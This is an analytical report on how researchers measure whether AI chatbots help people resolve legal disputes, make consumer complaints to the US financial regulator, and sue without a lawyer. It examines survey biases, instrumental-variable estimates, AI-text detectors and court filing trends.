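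Forgetting does little to distort a comparison if both groups forget the same things, but people may be especially likely to forget a dispute that a chatbot helped them end with one email. Suppose 200 people used a chatbot for a minor problem and 150 resolved it, while 200 others had a similar problem, did not use a chatbot, and 140 resolved it. If both groups forget 10% of their unresolved problems, but chatbot users forget 40% of their resolved ones and the others forget 20%, the survey would record 90 resolved problems out of 135 for the users and 112 out of 166 for the others. Both rates are about 67%, so the survey would miss the chatbot's 5-point benefit. People may also forget that they asked a chatbot, which would put some users in the comparison group and shrink any difference.

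People can also misdate their problems. Someone whose dispute began 27 months ago may remember it as two years ago and report it in a survey covering the past two years. Older disputes are more likely to be over, and the people involved would be less likely to have used a chatbot, so including them would make non-users look more successful. Some surveys have reduced this error by asking about everything since a memorable date, 1 January three years earlier. Interviewing the same people repeatedly reduces it further. In 2010 the English and Welsh survey began to reinterview people after about 18 months. Its interviewers asked only about the time since the last interview and followed up on problems that had been unresolved then.

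### Wording, lists and mode

Calling problems "legal" in a survey also affects comparisons between people who sought help and people who didn't. In the experiment described earlier, the word led about a fifth of the people with a problem not to report one, and they were probably not a random fifth. *What makes a legal problem?* (Balmer, Denvir and colleagues, 2026) varied the features of a dispute in experiments and found that these features affect whether people see it as legal. People who do see it that way are more likely to seek legal help. *Measuring the Perceived (In)accessibility of Courts and Lawyers* (Denvir, 2025) notes that studies around the world consistently find that most people who successfully resolve civil problems do so without a court. A survey about "legal problems" therefore tends to miss disputes that people settled by themselves, which are the successes among those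 who didn't seek help.

Including only problems that people found "difficult to solve" also removes successes from the helped group, since good help can make a problem easy to solve. Filtering by seriousness instead avoids this, as long as the seriousness rating does not depend on how the dispute went.

Interviewers in Australia in 2008 and Moldova in 2011 asked only whether people had sought help, but a significant minority of people who look for help never get it. This can also make help look less effective than it is. If help raises the share of problems resolved by 10 percentage points but 30% of those who sought it never got it, comparing seekers with non-seekers would show a gain of only 7 points, even with no other bias. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot one question, gets a vague reply and closes the window has sought help without getting it.

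Longer lists of problems help people remember more, although the OECD says experiments on this were inconclusive and the effect varied by type of problem. Interviewers in Northern Ireland asked about 110 types of problem in 2005, while interviewers in India in 2017 asked only whether people had had a dispute in the past five years. Long lists tire people, who may then answer carelessly, but short ones leave more to interpretation. People can misunderstand even familiar words. In interviews in England and Wales from 2006 to 2009, many took "discrimination" to mean rude or insensitive behaviour.

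The effect of survey mode, such as online or face to face, is harder to measure. Pleasence, Balmer and Sandefur (2016), in *Apples and Oranges*, counted at least 28 large national surveys, which differed in mode, length, types of problem and reference period. The major surveys in England and Wales went from face-to-face interviews in 2012 to telephone in 2014 and online in 2015, but other things changed along with the mode. Only an experiment that assigned people to modes at random would isolate the effect.

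For a study of AI help, the bigger worry about online surveys is that they overstate how common AI help is, because they leave out people who are not online and so cannot use a chatbot. A likely advantage is that people often admit embarrassing things more readily on a screen than to an interviewer, since avoiding embarrassment is part of the appeal of chatbots. Rose (2026), in *Many consumers willing to ask AI instead of a solicitor*, reports a survey of 2,000 people by Uswitch, a price comparison website, in which 39% would consider using AI in place of a solicitor. Not wanting to feel embarrassed or judged was a reason given by 21%.

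### Satisfaction, results and treatment

People who got help often look better off when surveys measure satisfaction. In a 1994 American Bar Association survey of 3,087 low- and moderate-income households, satisfaction with how a problem ended was highest among those who had used the justice system or another outside helper, and lowest among those who dealt with the problem alone or did nothing. A researcher could therefore find that people who got help resolved fewer problems but were more satisfied with how they ended, and both findings could mislead.

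People who win tend to think well of whoever advised them, regardless of how good the advice was. Those who feel that someone listened to them and treated them politely also judge the outcome itself as fairer. Chatbots are patient and polite at any hour. JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs. If so, changes that raise satisfaction could make the advice worse.

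Researchers can limit how much the result influences people's ratings by asking for facts, such as the sum recovered and the date, before asking for opinions. They can also ask about the quality of the help before people know the result.

Self-reports of harm also miss the errors that people don't notice. In the Uswitch survey, nearly a quarter of people who had asked AI for advice of any kind said that wrong guidance had caused them a real problem, from financial losses to embarrassment. A tenant who gives up a valid claim because a chatbot wrongly said it was too late may never find out, and would then be missing from that figure.

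### The JUSTICE survey of chatbot users

The best available evidence on how the British public uses chatbots for legal problems comes from a survey by JUSTICE, a law reform charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. From December 2025 to January 2026 they surveyed 3,287 people through Prolific, an online platform that pays people to take part in research, using quotas for age, gender and ethnicity to match the population. In the past two years, 1,428 respondents had had a legal dispute, and 233 of them (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it.

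Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64, although disputes were about equally common at every age. Chatbot users were also more likely to be male and employed. Prolific's members are probably more comfortable with technology than other people their age, so the true rate of use at the time may have been lower than 16.3%, though it may well have grown since.

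Of the 233 users invited to share their conversations, 77 did. They wanted to know their rights, have a solicitor's email put into ordinary language, or improve a draft complaint. One asked for a script for a phone call with a bailiff, and another asked what to make of their solicitor checking a building's height on Google Maps. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) quotes a renter's query: "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit". The query doesn't show whether the renter got the deposit back.

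The published results describe who used chatbots and what for, but they don't include outcomes. A conversation about a dispute usually ends long before the dispute is over. The 77 people also chose which chats to share, and may have left out the most private ones or those in which the chatbot didn't help.

Even with a question about outcomes, comparing chatbot users with non-users would be misleading. Chatbot users used an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. They may have had more serious disputes, which would make chatbots look less helpful, or they may have been more persistent, which would make chatbots look more helpful. Only 6% of users relied on AI alone, and that group of about 14 people is too small to show what a chatbot achieves by itself.

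The figures on solicitors are just as hard to interpret. Among chatbot users, 33.9% had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of non-users. Some may have used the chatbot because they could not afford a solicitor, or decided after a chat that they did not need one. Others may have had consumer disputes too small to take to a solicitor. Both percentages also look high compared with rates of lawyer use in other surveys, so the sample may contain an unusually large share of disputes that people thought of as legal.

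Women, older people and the unemployed use chatbots less, and JUSTICE concludes that the justice gap may be widening for them. That would follow if chatbots improved outcomes, but the survey shows only that use is unequal. If chatbots often gave bad advice, using them less would leave these groups better off.

Planned follow-up interviews with participants would begin to explore whether people act on what chatbots tell them and how this affects the way disputes end. Interviews could trace how a particular answer led to a letter and the letter to a refund, which no questionnaire does well, but they could not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Estimating that would require at least asking all 1,428 people how their disputes ended and adjusting for how serious and how old the disputes were. Even without bias, with 233 users in the sample, the difference in resolution rates would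 have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, which is probably larger than most plausible effects of a chatbot.

### Complaints that people decide not to make

Official records don't show some effects of AI help, because they leave out people who decide not to act. *LeO* (Rose, 2026), an article on the trade news site Legal Futures, describes Ipsos research commissioned by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales. Of 2,196 adults, 22% had made or considered a formal complaint about a regulated service in the past year, and 54% of these had used an AI tool to help them. Among those who used AI to decide whether to complain, 47% said it had influenced them not to and 32% to go ahead.

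This difference comes from a small sample. About 480 people had made or considered a complaint, and about 260 of them had used AI, so at most about 260 used it to decide. If all 260 did, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 4 to 26 points, and with fewer people it would be wider.

The finding can be true even though the Legal Ombudsman's *2025/26 annual complaints data and insight* records a 37% rise in new complaints, to 14,259. Suppose 200 people ask a chatbot whether to complain and, in line with the survey, it sways 94 against and 64 in favour. If only half of the 94 would otherwise have complained, the chatbot prevents 47 complaints. If 60 of the 64 would otherwise have stayed silent, it adds 60 complaints. Total complaints then rise by 13, although the chatbot discourages more people than it encourages. Something unrelated to AI could also explain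 the rise, and the Ombudsman stresses that poor service ultimately drives demand.

The same caution applies to court statistics. County court claims rose by 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. JUSTICE notes that this is only a correlation and that the courts were also recovering from the pandemic.

The Ombudsman also reviewed 100 randomly chosen complaint files and another 100 about home purchases. It found evidence of AI use in 51% of files, and a possible link between heavier use and a worse effect on resolving the complaint. That link is weak evidence of harm because reviewers identified AI use partly by unsupported legal references and the lack of a clear request for a remedy, which make a complaint harder to resolve whoever wrote it. Reviewers would probably have mistaken a short, clear letter drafted with a chatbot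 for the person's own work. People with long and bitter disputes may also use AI more, which is the selection problem again.

### When giving up is a good outcome

The Ombudsman says it has no insight into what guidance the AI gave or whether it led to fair outcomes, so the 47% could be good news or bad news. A tenant who put a hole in the wall would be sensible to drop a dispute over £400. If the chance of winning is 10%, the claim is worth £40 on average, and gathering the evidence might take ten hours. For a tenant with a few scuff marks and a 75% chance, the claim is worth £300 on average for the same ten hours of work, and a chatbot that talked them out of the dispute would have harmed them.

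Surveys differ on whether abandoned attempts to resolve a problem count as unmet legal need. The OECD describes a 2006 New Zealand study that included them. The narrowest definition in Colombia's 2012 survey included them only if people were dissatisfied with their decision to stop. The Colombian rule allows for people who had good reasons to let a matter go, but it depends on them knowing what they gave up. A tenant who gives up a dispute because they wrongly believe that landlords can charge for scuff marks would have no reason to be dissatisfied, so they would not be counted.

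If a tenant accepts a chatbot's advice that they have no claim and moves on, the survey counts the problem as resolved because it is over. A chatbot that talked everyone out of every dispute could therefore have a resolution rate close to 100%, and many of its users might be grateful for the peace of mind.

To find out whether a chatbot was right to advise people to drop their claims, researchers need a judgement of each claim that is independent of both the person and the chatbot. They could collect the facts and documents when people first ask for help, and have housing or complaints specialists rate each claim as strong or weak without knowing what the person did next. If 94 people dropped their complaints after using a chatbot and the specialists rated 70 of the claims as weak and 24 as strong, the chatbot would have spared up to 70 people a pointless effort and led up to 24 to give up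 a good chance of redress. Some of the people with weak claims and some with strong ones would have stopped anyway, so the specialists would also have to rate claims from a comparison group. Reviewing every case would be expensive, but a random sample of a few hundred chatbot users and a few hundred people from the comparison group would be enough to detect a large difference in the share of strong claims that people abandoned.

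## AI-drafted complaints to the US consumer finance regulator

Complaint records show how companies responded to people who complained, but leave out people who decided not to. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer*, analysed 1,134,512 complaints that Americans made about financial companies between March 2015 and March 2024. They estimate that drafting a complaint with a language model raised a person's chance of getting something from the company by 6.9 percentage points. The main threat to that estimate is selection bias, which much of the study attempts to remove.

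### The complaint process and what counts as relief

The complaints went to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis. Suppose a credit bureau, a company that compiles people's borrowing records for lenders, lists a loan that someone never took out. The person can complain to the CFPB online, by phone or by post. The CFPB usually forwards the complaint within a day, and the company has 15 days to answer, or up to 60 if it sends an interim reply first. The company then chooses a label for its own response. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives three main ones:

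| Label | What the company reports doing | Share of complaints, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed with monetary relief | Giving the customer a measurable sum | Under 1% |
| Closed with non-monetary relief | Correcting a credit report, stopping a debt collector's calls, restoring access to an account | 37% |
| Closed with explanation | Writing an explanation but giving no relief | 53% |

Companies returned most of the rest without a substantive answer, for example because they suspected fraud.

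Shin and colleagues counted either monetary or other relief as a success. Most of that relief is now a change to a credit report. Credit reporting accounted for 88% of complaints in 2025, and only 0.02% of those complaints led to a payment. By contrast, 12% of credit card complaints led to a payment and 19% led to some other relief.

The study covers only people who agreed to let the CFPB publish what they wrote. Its main analysis uses 244,407 complaints from the 16 months after ChatGPT's release, while the CFPB received about 1.66 million in 2023 alone.

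### Finding the AI-drafted complaints

Nobody recorded whether a complainant had used AI, so the researchers ran every text through a commercial detector that estimates the probability that AI helped to write it. *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, identifies the detector as Winston AI. Most complaints scored below 5%, and a smaller cluster scored above 99%. The researchers treated complaints scoring 99% or more as AI-drafted and those scoring 5% or less as human-written, and excluded the rest from the comparison.

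The AI-drafted share of complaints was close to zero until ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and reached 9.8% by March 2024. It rose first in areas where many people speak a language other than English at home.

Complaints filed before ChatGPT's release were almost certainly written by people, and almost none of them scored 99%, so the detector rarely mistook human writing for AI. The overall error rate was too low for the rate to have been high even in the areas with the most non-English speakers. But these early complaints don't show how often the detector missed AI use. Someone who rewrote ChatGPT's draft in their own words would probably have scored lower, and so been counted as human or excluded for a middling score. If confident writers edit more, the AI-drafted group would contain too many people who write poorly, and AI users would seem to have worse prospects than they really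 do.

A second detector agreed with the first on 94.1% of texts. That is less reassuring than it sounds if the researchers compared the two on a typical mix of complaints. Two detectors that each flagged a random 4% would agree about 92% of the time. (A later section covers AI text detection in court filings.)

Companies gave relief for 49.3% of the AI-drafted complaints and 39.9% of the human-written ones, a gap of 9.4 points. The reported test statistic implies that about 4% of the sample, or some 10,000 complaints, were AI-drafted. Among complaints from the same period about the same kind of issue, the gap was about 5 points. So roughly half of the raw gap came from AI users complaining about different things, or at different times.

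### Using neighbourhoods as an instrument

Even among people complaining about the same issue, those who use AI may be more persistent or have weaker cases. An instrumental variable, such as the random offer described earlier, avoids this problem. Shin and colleagues had no random offer, so they used two facts about each complainant's zip code from 2017–2021 census surveys: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Internet access makes AI easier to use, and speaking another language at home makes help with written English more valuable.

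The basic calculation is the same as for an offer. In an invented example, two groups of areas are alike except for language. AI drafts 4% of complaints in the first group and 9% in the second, and companies give relief for 40% of complaints in the first and 40.35% in the second. An extra 5 percentage points of AI use came with an extra 0.35 points of relief, so the estimated effect of using AI is 0.35 / 0.05 = 7 points. It doesn't matter which individuals chose to use AI, because the calculation compares areas. But if people in the second group had more generous banks, and that explained the 0.35 points, AI would have had no effect.

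Shin and colleagues used a variant that works on individual complaints, called two-stage residual inclusion:

1. In the first stage, they predicted the probability that each complaint was AI-drafted from the two instruments, the month, the state, the financial product, the issue and the area's income, education, employment and number of households. Both instruments raised the probability.
2. They calculated a residual for each complaint, which is the gap between the prediction and what the person did, scaled by the uncertainty of the prediction. If the predicted probability is 4%, the residual is (1 − 0.04) / √(0.04 × 0.96) = 4.9 for someone who used AI and −0.2 for someone who did not. It stands for reasons to use AI that the data do not include, such as poor written English.
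3. In the second stage, they predicted relief from AI use, the residual, the same controls and 384 numbers that summarise the meaning of the text.

In the second stage, AI use adds 6.9 percentage points to the chance of relief (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). The coefficient on the residual is −0.005, and the two residuals in the example differ by 5.1, so the AI user's chance of relief would be 0.005 × 5.1 = 0.026, or 2.6 points, lower than the other person's without the effect of AI. An analyst who ignored this difference would estimate a gain of only about 4.3 points.

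Shin and colleagues conclude that AI may act as an "equalizer". If the estimate is right, people who used AI would have done worse without it than similar people who did not use it. This does not show that they gained more from AI than other people would have, and the data exclude anyone who never complained.

### Whether the instruments can carry the estimate

The method fails if internet access or home language affects relief other than through AI use. Shin and colleagues argue that the staff who handle complaints focus on the text and would not look up an area's language statistics. That is probably true, but relief could differ between areas for other reasons. People in different areas may use different banks, have different errors on their credit reports or get help from relatives who write better English. Some may be more likely to hire a credit repair firm, which charges customers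 to dispute negative entries on their reports.

As a check, Shin and colleagues looked at 624,588 complaints from January 2017 to October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. If the instruments affected relief other than through AI use, they should have predicted it then too. In the 2025 version of the paper, areas with less internet access got slightly more relief in this period. The link was statistically significant, and the researchers advised caution about that instrument. In the published analysis, which also controls for the meaning of the text, the instruments did not predict relief to a statistically significant degree.

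This check is inconclusive because the instruments barely change AI use. Non-English speakers made up around 4% of residents in the fifth of areas with the fewest of them, and around 60% in the top fifth. In the first-stage results, moving from the bottom fifth to the top raises the AI-drafted share of complaints by only about 0.6 percentage points. If AI use raises the chance of relief by 6.9 points, the relief rate should be about 0.04 points higher in the top fifth, or one extra success in every 2,400 complaints. The earlier data cannot rule out a direct difference in relief of half a point between the two groups, which is more than ten times as large.

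For the same reason, the instruments by themselves would give a much wider confidence interval than the published one. With 50,000 complaints in each of the two groups of areas, chance alone could move the difference in relief by 0.6 points either way. Dividing that by 0.006, as in the simple calculation, gives a margin of error of 100 points, and using all the areas and both instruments would narrow it only a little. The published margin is 2 points because the second stage also compares AI-drafted and human complaints directly, and assumes that the residual captures the hidden differences in exactly the right form. The 6.9-point estimate therefore rests mostly on that comparison and assumption.

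A third analysis compared areas where people eventually used AI for complaints with areas where nobody did. After ChatGPT's release, the relief rate rose by 5.7 points more in the areas where people used AI. But if AI drafted one complaint in ten there, a 6.9-point effect on those complaints would raise the area's relief rate by only 0.7 points. Most of the 5.7-point difference must then have another cause, such as a change in how companies treated the kinds of complaint that are common in those areas.

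The direct comparison is more believable. It gives a gain of 4 or 5 points after adjusting for the issue and date, though unrecorded differences between the two groups could explain some of it.

### Presentation and substance

AI could help people by improving how a complaint reads or by changing what it contains, for example by adding a relevant rule or a clear request. To test the effect of wording alone, Shin and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,010 participants. They had ChatGPT edit 20 real complaints for clarity, coherence or professionalism without changing the facts. In the first experiment, 301 people imagined that they handled complaints for a company. Each read five complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer money. The edited complaints scored 0.31 points higher. The result was almost the same (0.32) among 303 graduates who had worked in finance.

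The third experiment had 406 participants and 50 new complaints, which ChatGPT edited without making them longer. The effect fell to 0.17, so some of the gain in the first two experiments may have come from length, although the different complaints may also explain the drop.

We can compare these effects with a pilot study in which participants rated complaints from before ChatGPT. Complaints that had won money scored 4.75 on average, against 4.20 for those that had not. Editing raised ratings by between a third and three-fifths of that difference. But individual ratings varied by almost 2 points around those averages, so the participants' judgements only loosely matched the companies' decisions.

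The experiments are good evidence that polished writing can influence a person who reads carefully and has money to offer. Many real complaints don't get that kind of reader. TransUnion, one of the three big credit bureaus, had 171 workers to respond to disputes covering 38 million entries in 2021, according to ProPublica (2026). That is more than 220,000 per worker. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) identifies replies that the bureaus sent in nearly identical form more than 1,000 times. Clearer writing is unlikely to matter much when a company replies with a template.

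The field data also suggest that AI-drafted complaints differ in content from other complaints. The 2025 version of the paper estimated a gain of 10.3 points without controlling for the meaning of the text. The published version added that control and its estimate is lower, probably because the control removed differences in what people complained about. The control may also have removed real benefits, if AI helped people include facts they would have left out.

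A drafting tool in the CFPB's complaint form could make decisions more accurate if AI helps people explain what happened. But if companies simply reward good prose, people with equally strong claims get different results. Shin and colleagues suggest that regulators check for this.

### Relief that does not end the problem

Each company decides for itself whether to report that it gave relief. In its 2026 report, the CFPB found that companies generally chose a label that matched their letter, and that most mistakes involved recording relief as an explanation. But credit bureaus have used the labels inconsistently. In 2022, TransUnion reported relief in most complaints and Experian in nearly half, while Equifax reported none, according to the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2023). Equifax's letters suggested that it gave relief about as often as the others.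 In June 2026, the CFPB acknowledged that companies had been applying different definitions of non-monetary relief and issued a new manual.

A complaint can also end in relief without ending the problem. ProPublica describes a Texan who complained about all three credit bureaus over a fraudulent account on their credit report. Only Equifax gave relief. This is one success out of three in the data, but a lender who checks Experian will still see the account. Another complainant, Rebecca Sheppard, had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit record, and her credit score fell by about 85 points. She sued all three bureaus in January 2026 after they replied that they had verified the debt, and the complaint data will still show three failures even if she wins.

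Relief can also be undeserved, because some people and credit repair firms dispute accurate negative entries. If a bureau deletes a true record of missed payments, the person gets a favourable outcome, but the next lender loses useful information. An AI tool that wrote persuasive complaints regardless of the facts would do well on a measure based on relief.

Relief is a rough measure of a favourable outcome and a poor measure of resolution, as the earlier sections define those terms. Researchers could check how well relief tracks resolution by contacting a sample of complainants six months later and asking whether the error had gone from all three credit reports.

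### An outcome that moves

Relief rates have changed sharply for reasons that have nothing to do with how people write. The credit bureaus' rates show this most clearly:

| Year | Relief that the credit bureaus reported |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Nearly 25% of complaints |
| 2021 | Under 2% |
| 2022 | Most complaints at TransUnion, nearly half at Experian, none at Equifax |
| 2024 | Nearly 20% at Experian |
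| 2025 | Under 1% at Experian; by October, TransUnion's rate was about half its earlier level |

In 2021 the bureaus dismissed most complaints because they suspected, without good evidence, that third parties had written them. They changed course after the CFPB criticised them. ProPublica links the falls in 2025 to the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB, which removed the threat of enforcement. Equifax, which had signed a legally binding agreement with the agency just before the change of government, showed no similar fall. TransUnion says it changed how it handles third-party complaints, and Experian says it investigates all legitimate complaints.

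Monetary relief also appears to have become much less common. Helhoski and VanderKnyff report in *It Just Got Harder to Make a Financial Complaint (And Get Relief)* that 4% of complaints ended in monetary relief in 2019 and 0.8% in 2025. AI drafting went from nonexistent to common over the same years, but that overlap alone doesn't show that AI made complaints less effective.

A change in the mix of complaints can explain almost all of the fall in the share that bring money. Credit reporting complaints, which almost never bring money, rose from about 43% of the total in 2019 to 88% in 2025. If all the monetary relief in 2019 went to the other 57%, their success rate was 4 / 0.57 = 7%. At that rate, the 12% of complaints about other things in 2025 would give an overall success rate of 0.84%, very close to the actual figure. The number of people who got money probably rose, from around 14,000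 in 2019 to around 53,000 in 2025. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) puts the total paid at $93.5 million in 2024 and about $105 million in 2025, a rise of 12%, while complaints rose by 108%.

Shin and colleagues controlled for month and product, which removes changes that affect all companies equally and changes in the mix of products. An earlier version of the paper reports similar results after controlling for company. But none of these controls would account for a company changing its practice partway through the data. A study covering 2024 and 2025 would need to compare AI-drafted and human-written complaints to the same company in the same month.

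Such a study has also become much harder. In August 2026 the CFPB stopped publishing the text of new complaints, calling the texts unverified and one-sided. Jacobs (2026), in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*, notes that companies had criticised the system for years. Researchers can still run a detector on the older texts, which remain available, but only the agency and the company can read the new ones.

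### When most complaints are polished

The estimate of 6.9 points comes from a period when AI drafted fewer than one complaint in ten. Whether the gain would last if almost everyone used AI depends on what causes it. If a clear complaint helps the handler understand what went wrong, everyone can benefit. But if the handler has the time or money to give relief to only 40 people in every 100 and picks the most convincing complaints, AI users get relief at the expense of others, and the total would still be 40 if all 100 used AI.

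In the first two experiments, about three-quarters of the complaints were edited versions, and the unedited ones still scored lower. So edited complaints can keep their advantage when most complaints are edited. But the experiments cannot show whether editing raises total relief or only shifts it between complainants, because participants had no budget and could rate every complaint highly.

Total complaints to the CFPB more than doubled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of cases in which the three credit bureaus reported non-monetary relief rose about 60%, from 1.3 million to 2.1 million. The CFPB lists AI tools among the causes of the growth, along with credit repair firms and social media influencers. In response, it now requires people who create an online account to verify both an email address and a mobile phone number, and tells them to dispute an error with the credit bureau before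 they complain. People who write their own complaints about real errors face the same steps because of other people's behaviour. But enforcement weakened at the same time, and nobody has measured how much of the increase in complaints AI caused.

AI may also lead people to complain who would otherwise have stayed silent, and this could be its largest benefit. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot fully capture this effect. Suppose that 1,000 people use AI to complain, and 800 of them would have complained anyway. If AI raises the relief rate by 6.9 percentage points, 55 more of the 800 get relief. If 40% of the other 200 also get relief, that is another 80 people who would have received none without AI. Comparing complaints with one another misses those 80, because it treats the 200 as if they would have complained without AI. To count them, researchers would have to start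 from a sample of people with financial problems, as legal needs surveys do, and find out who complained.

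## AI and people who sue without a lawyer in US federal courts

Some people whose complaints fail go on to sue, as Rebecca Sheppard did over the student loan on her credit record. Suing in a US federal court takes more work than complaining to a regulator. The plaintiff must pay a $405 fee, unless the court waives it, and file a complaint that shows why the court can hear the case and gives enough facts to make the claim plausible. Judges dismiss complaints that fall short, often before the other side has answered.

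For two decades, self-represented (pro se) litigants took part in about one in nine federal civil cases. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers records of more than 4.5 million cases and leaves out prisoners, who sue under different rules, and mass litigation over single products. The self-represented share rose from 11.4% in fiscal 2023 to 14.5% in fiscal 2024 and 16.8% in fiscal 2025, which ended in September 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, while lawyers filed about as many cases as before.

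Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. They filed 39,167 cases without a lawyer in fiscal 2025, about twice the earlier average of 19,705. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896. The self-represented share grew most in areas such as civil rights and foreclosure, where much of the early work is writing a clear account of the facts, and barely changed in areas such as patents and securities.

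The federal court in Vermont had the steepest rise, from about 45 self-represented cases a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Almost all of the new cases asked the court to order the immigration agency to decide a delayed application. One widely shared Reddit guide told applicants to have Microsoft Copilot draft the suit and pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. An applicant who gets a decision soon after suing has what they wanted, however the court records the end of the case.

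### Whether AI caused the rise

ChatGPT reached the whole country on the same day, so researchers cannot compare courts that had it with courts that did not. Shah and Levy say they do not claim to identify a causal effect, but they also conclude that the courts face a "technology-driven increase".

Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, used prisoners as a comparison group because prisoners sue in the same courts but few of them can use a chatbot. The researchers measured how the gap between prisoners' and non-prisoners' self-represented shares changed in 89 court districts. Anything that affects both groups in a district equally, such as a new way of recording cases, does not change this gap. All three researchers work for micro1, which makes three of the legal AI benchmarks their paper cites, but the court analysis uses public records,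 not those benchmarks.

Compared with fiscal 2022, the non-prisoner share rose relative to the prisoner share by 0.3 percentage points in fiscal 2023, 1.5 in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The non-prisoner share itself rose 5.2 points over the three years. The 2025 estimate is larger partly because the prisoner share fell, as it had slowly for a decade. After adjusting for earlier trends, Zhang and colleagues estimate a relative rise of 5.7 points in 2025. They also looked for similar jumps around earlier dates, from 2008 to 2020, and found none nearly as large.

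The rise is therefore unusual, but the comparison with prisoners cannot rule out other causes that affect only people outside prison, such as missed mortgage payments. Prisoners already represented themselves in about 90% of their cases, so that share had little room to rise.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* suggests two such causes. One is economic hardship. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on debts get sued and cannot afford a lawyer. But people who get sued are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants fell. Hardship could still stop a plaintiff from hiring a lawyer. In *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study by a law scholar at the University of Miami, the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. The number with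 a waiver still grew, from about 1,760 to 2,310 a quarter, because the total rose. That growth is about 25% of the increase in self-represented plaintiffs, so the poorest plaintiffs do not account for most of it.

Georgetown Law also reports that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, around the Great Recession, and that their share went from 10% to 14%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the share in the courts' official tables stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% from fiscal 2005 to 2022. The 14% may come from a second database that Shah and Levy used, in which the share was about 14% before ChatGPT and nearly 20% in fiscal 2025. If so, the share rose about two-thirds as much around the recession as it has recently, though over a longer period. In Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts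 gives a much smaller increase in filings, nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013.

The reply is right that the recent growth began in 2021, before ChatGPT. But in the second database, the share dipped during the pandemic and only returned to its 2019 level of 14.1% by fiscal 2022.

The other suggested cause is that the federal government has cut back enforcement. By October 2025 the CFPB had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had lost 70% of its lawyers. People the government would once have protected may now have to sue for themselves. This could explain part of the jump of about 10,000 cases in fiscal 2025, but not the previous year's rise from 11.4% to 14.5%, because that fiscal year ended almost four months before the change of administration.

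Zhang and colleagues identify one clear effect of policy, a surge in petitions from detained immigrants in 2025. Their figures imply that immigration cases of all kinds, including Vermont's, accounted for roughly a tenth of the extra self-represented plaintiffs. AI probably explains a large part of the rest, given the timing and the types of cases that increased, but none of the studies can establish how much.

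### Detecting AI text in court filings

Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 of the complaints through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text, choosing 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. The flagged share rose each year after that, from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18.0% in the first months of 2026.

Shah and Levy sampled complaints from plaintiffs with and without lawyers, and they say that their archive under-represents those without. Georgetown Law mistakenly describes the 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented litigants. The 18% is not the share of self-represented plaintiffs who used AI. Since these plaintiffs file only about one case in six, lawyers probably wrote some of the flagged complaints. The 18% comes from 36 of 200 documents, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about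 13% to 24%.

The reply's other criticisms of the detector are stronger. The benchmark that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text, and some detectors wrongly flag the writing of people whose first language is not English. One false alarm in 800 older complaints shows that the detector rarely mistakes ordinary legal writing for AI, but it is weaker evidence about self-represented people. If they wrote 80 of the 800 and the detector flagged none of these, its true error rate for them could still be nearly 4%. But that error rate could not produce a rise from 1% to 18% unless the people filing had also changed a great deal.

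Undetected AI text is probably the larger problem. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing cut a detector's success rate from 70.3% to 4.6%. *SnapJudge* (2026) reports that a recent version of Pangram recognised only 32% of AI-written mathematical proofs when it read text extracted from PDFs. Courts also keep filings as PDFs, although complaints contain far fewer symbols for the extraction to garble.

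To calibrate AI detectors for legal writing, Stanford researchers collected filings in which judges had found invented citations, so AI use was close to certain (Stanford HAI, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*). They then estimated how many complaints in four state courts resembled those filings more than filings from before ChatGPT. More than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026 did. Depending on its settings, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints. Detectors calibrated this way probably also miss careful users, because people who leave fake citations in a filing are the least likely to have rewritten the rest.

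### Cases that have not ended yet

Like the survey comparisons described earlier, a simple comparison of how long old and new court cases last suffers from right-censoring. Shah and Levy give an example with two equally common kinds of case, one taking six months and the other 18. Suppose the data stop on 31 December 2025. Among cases filed in 2020, both kinds have ended, and the average length is 12 months. Among cases filed in spring 2025, only the six-month kind has ended, so the average is six months and the courts seem to have become twice as fast, even though nothing has changed.

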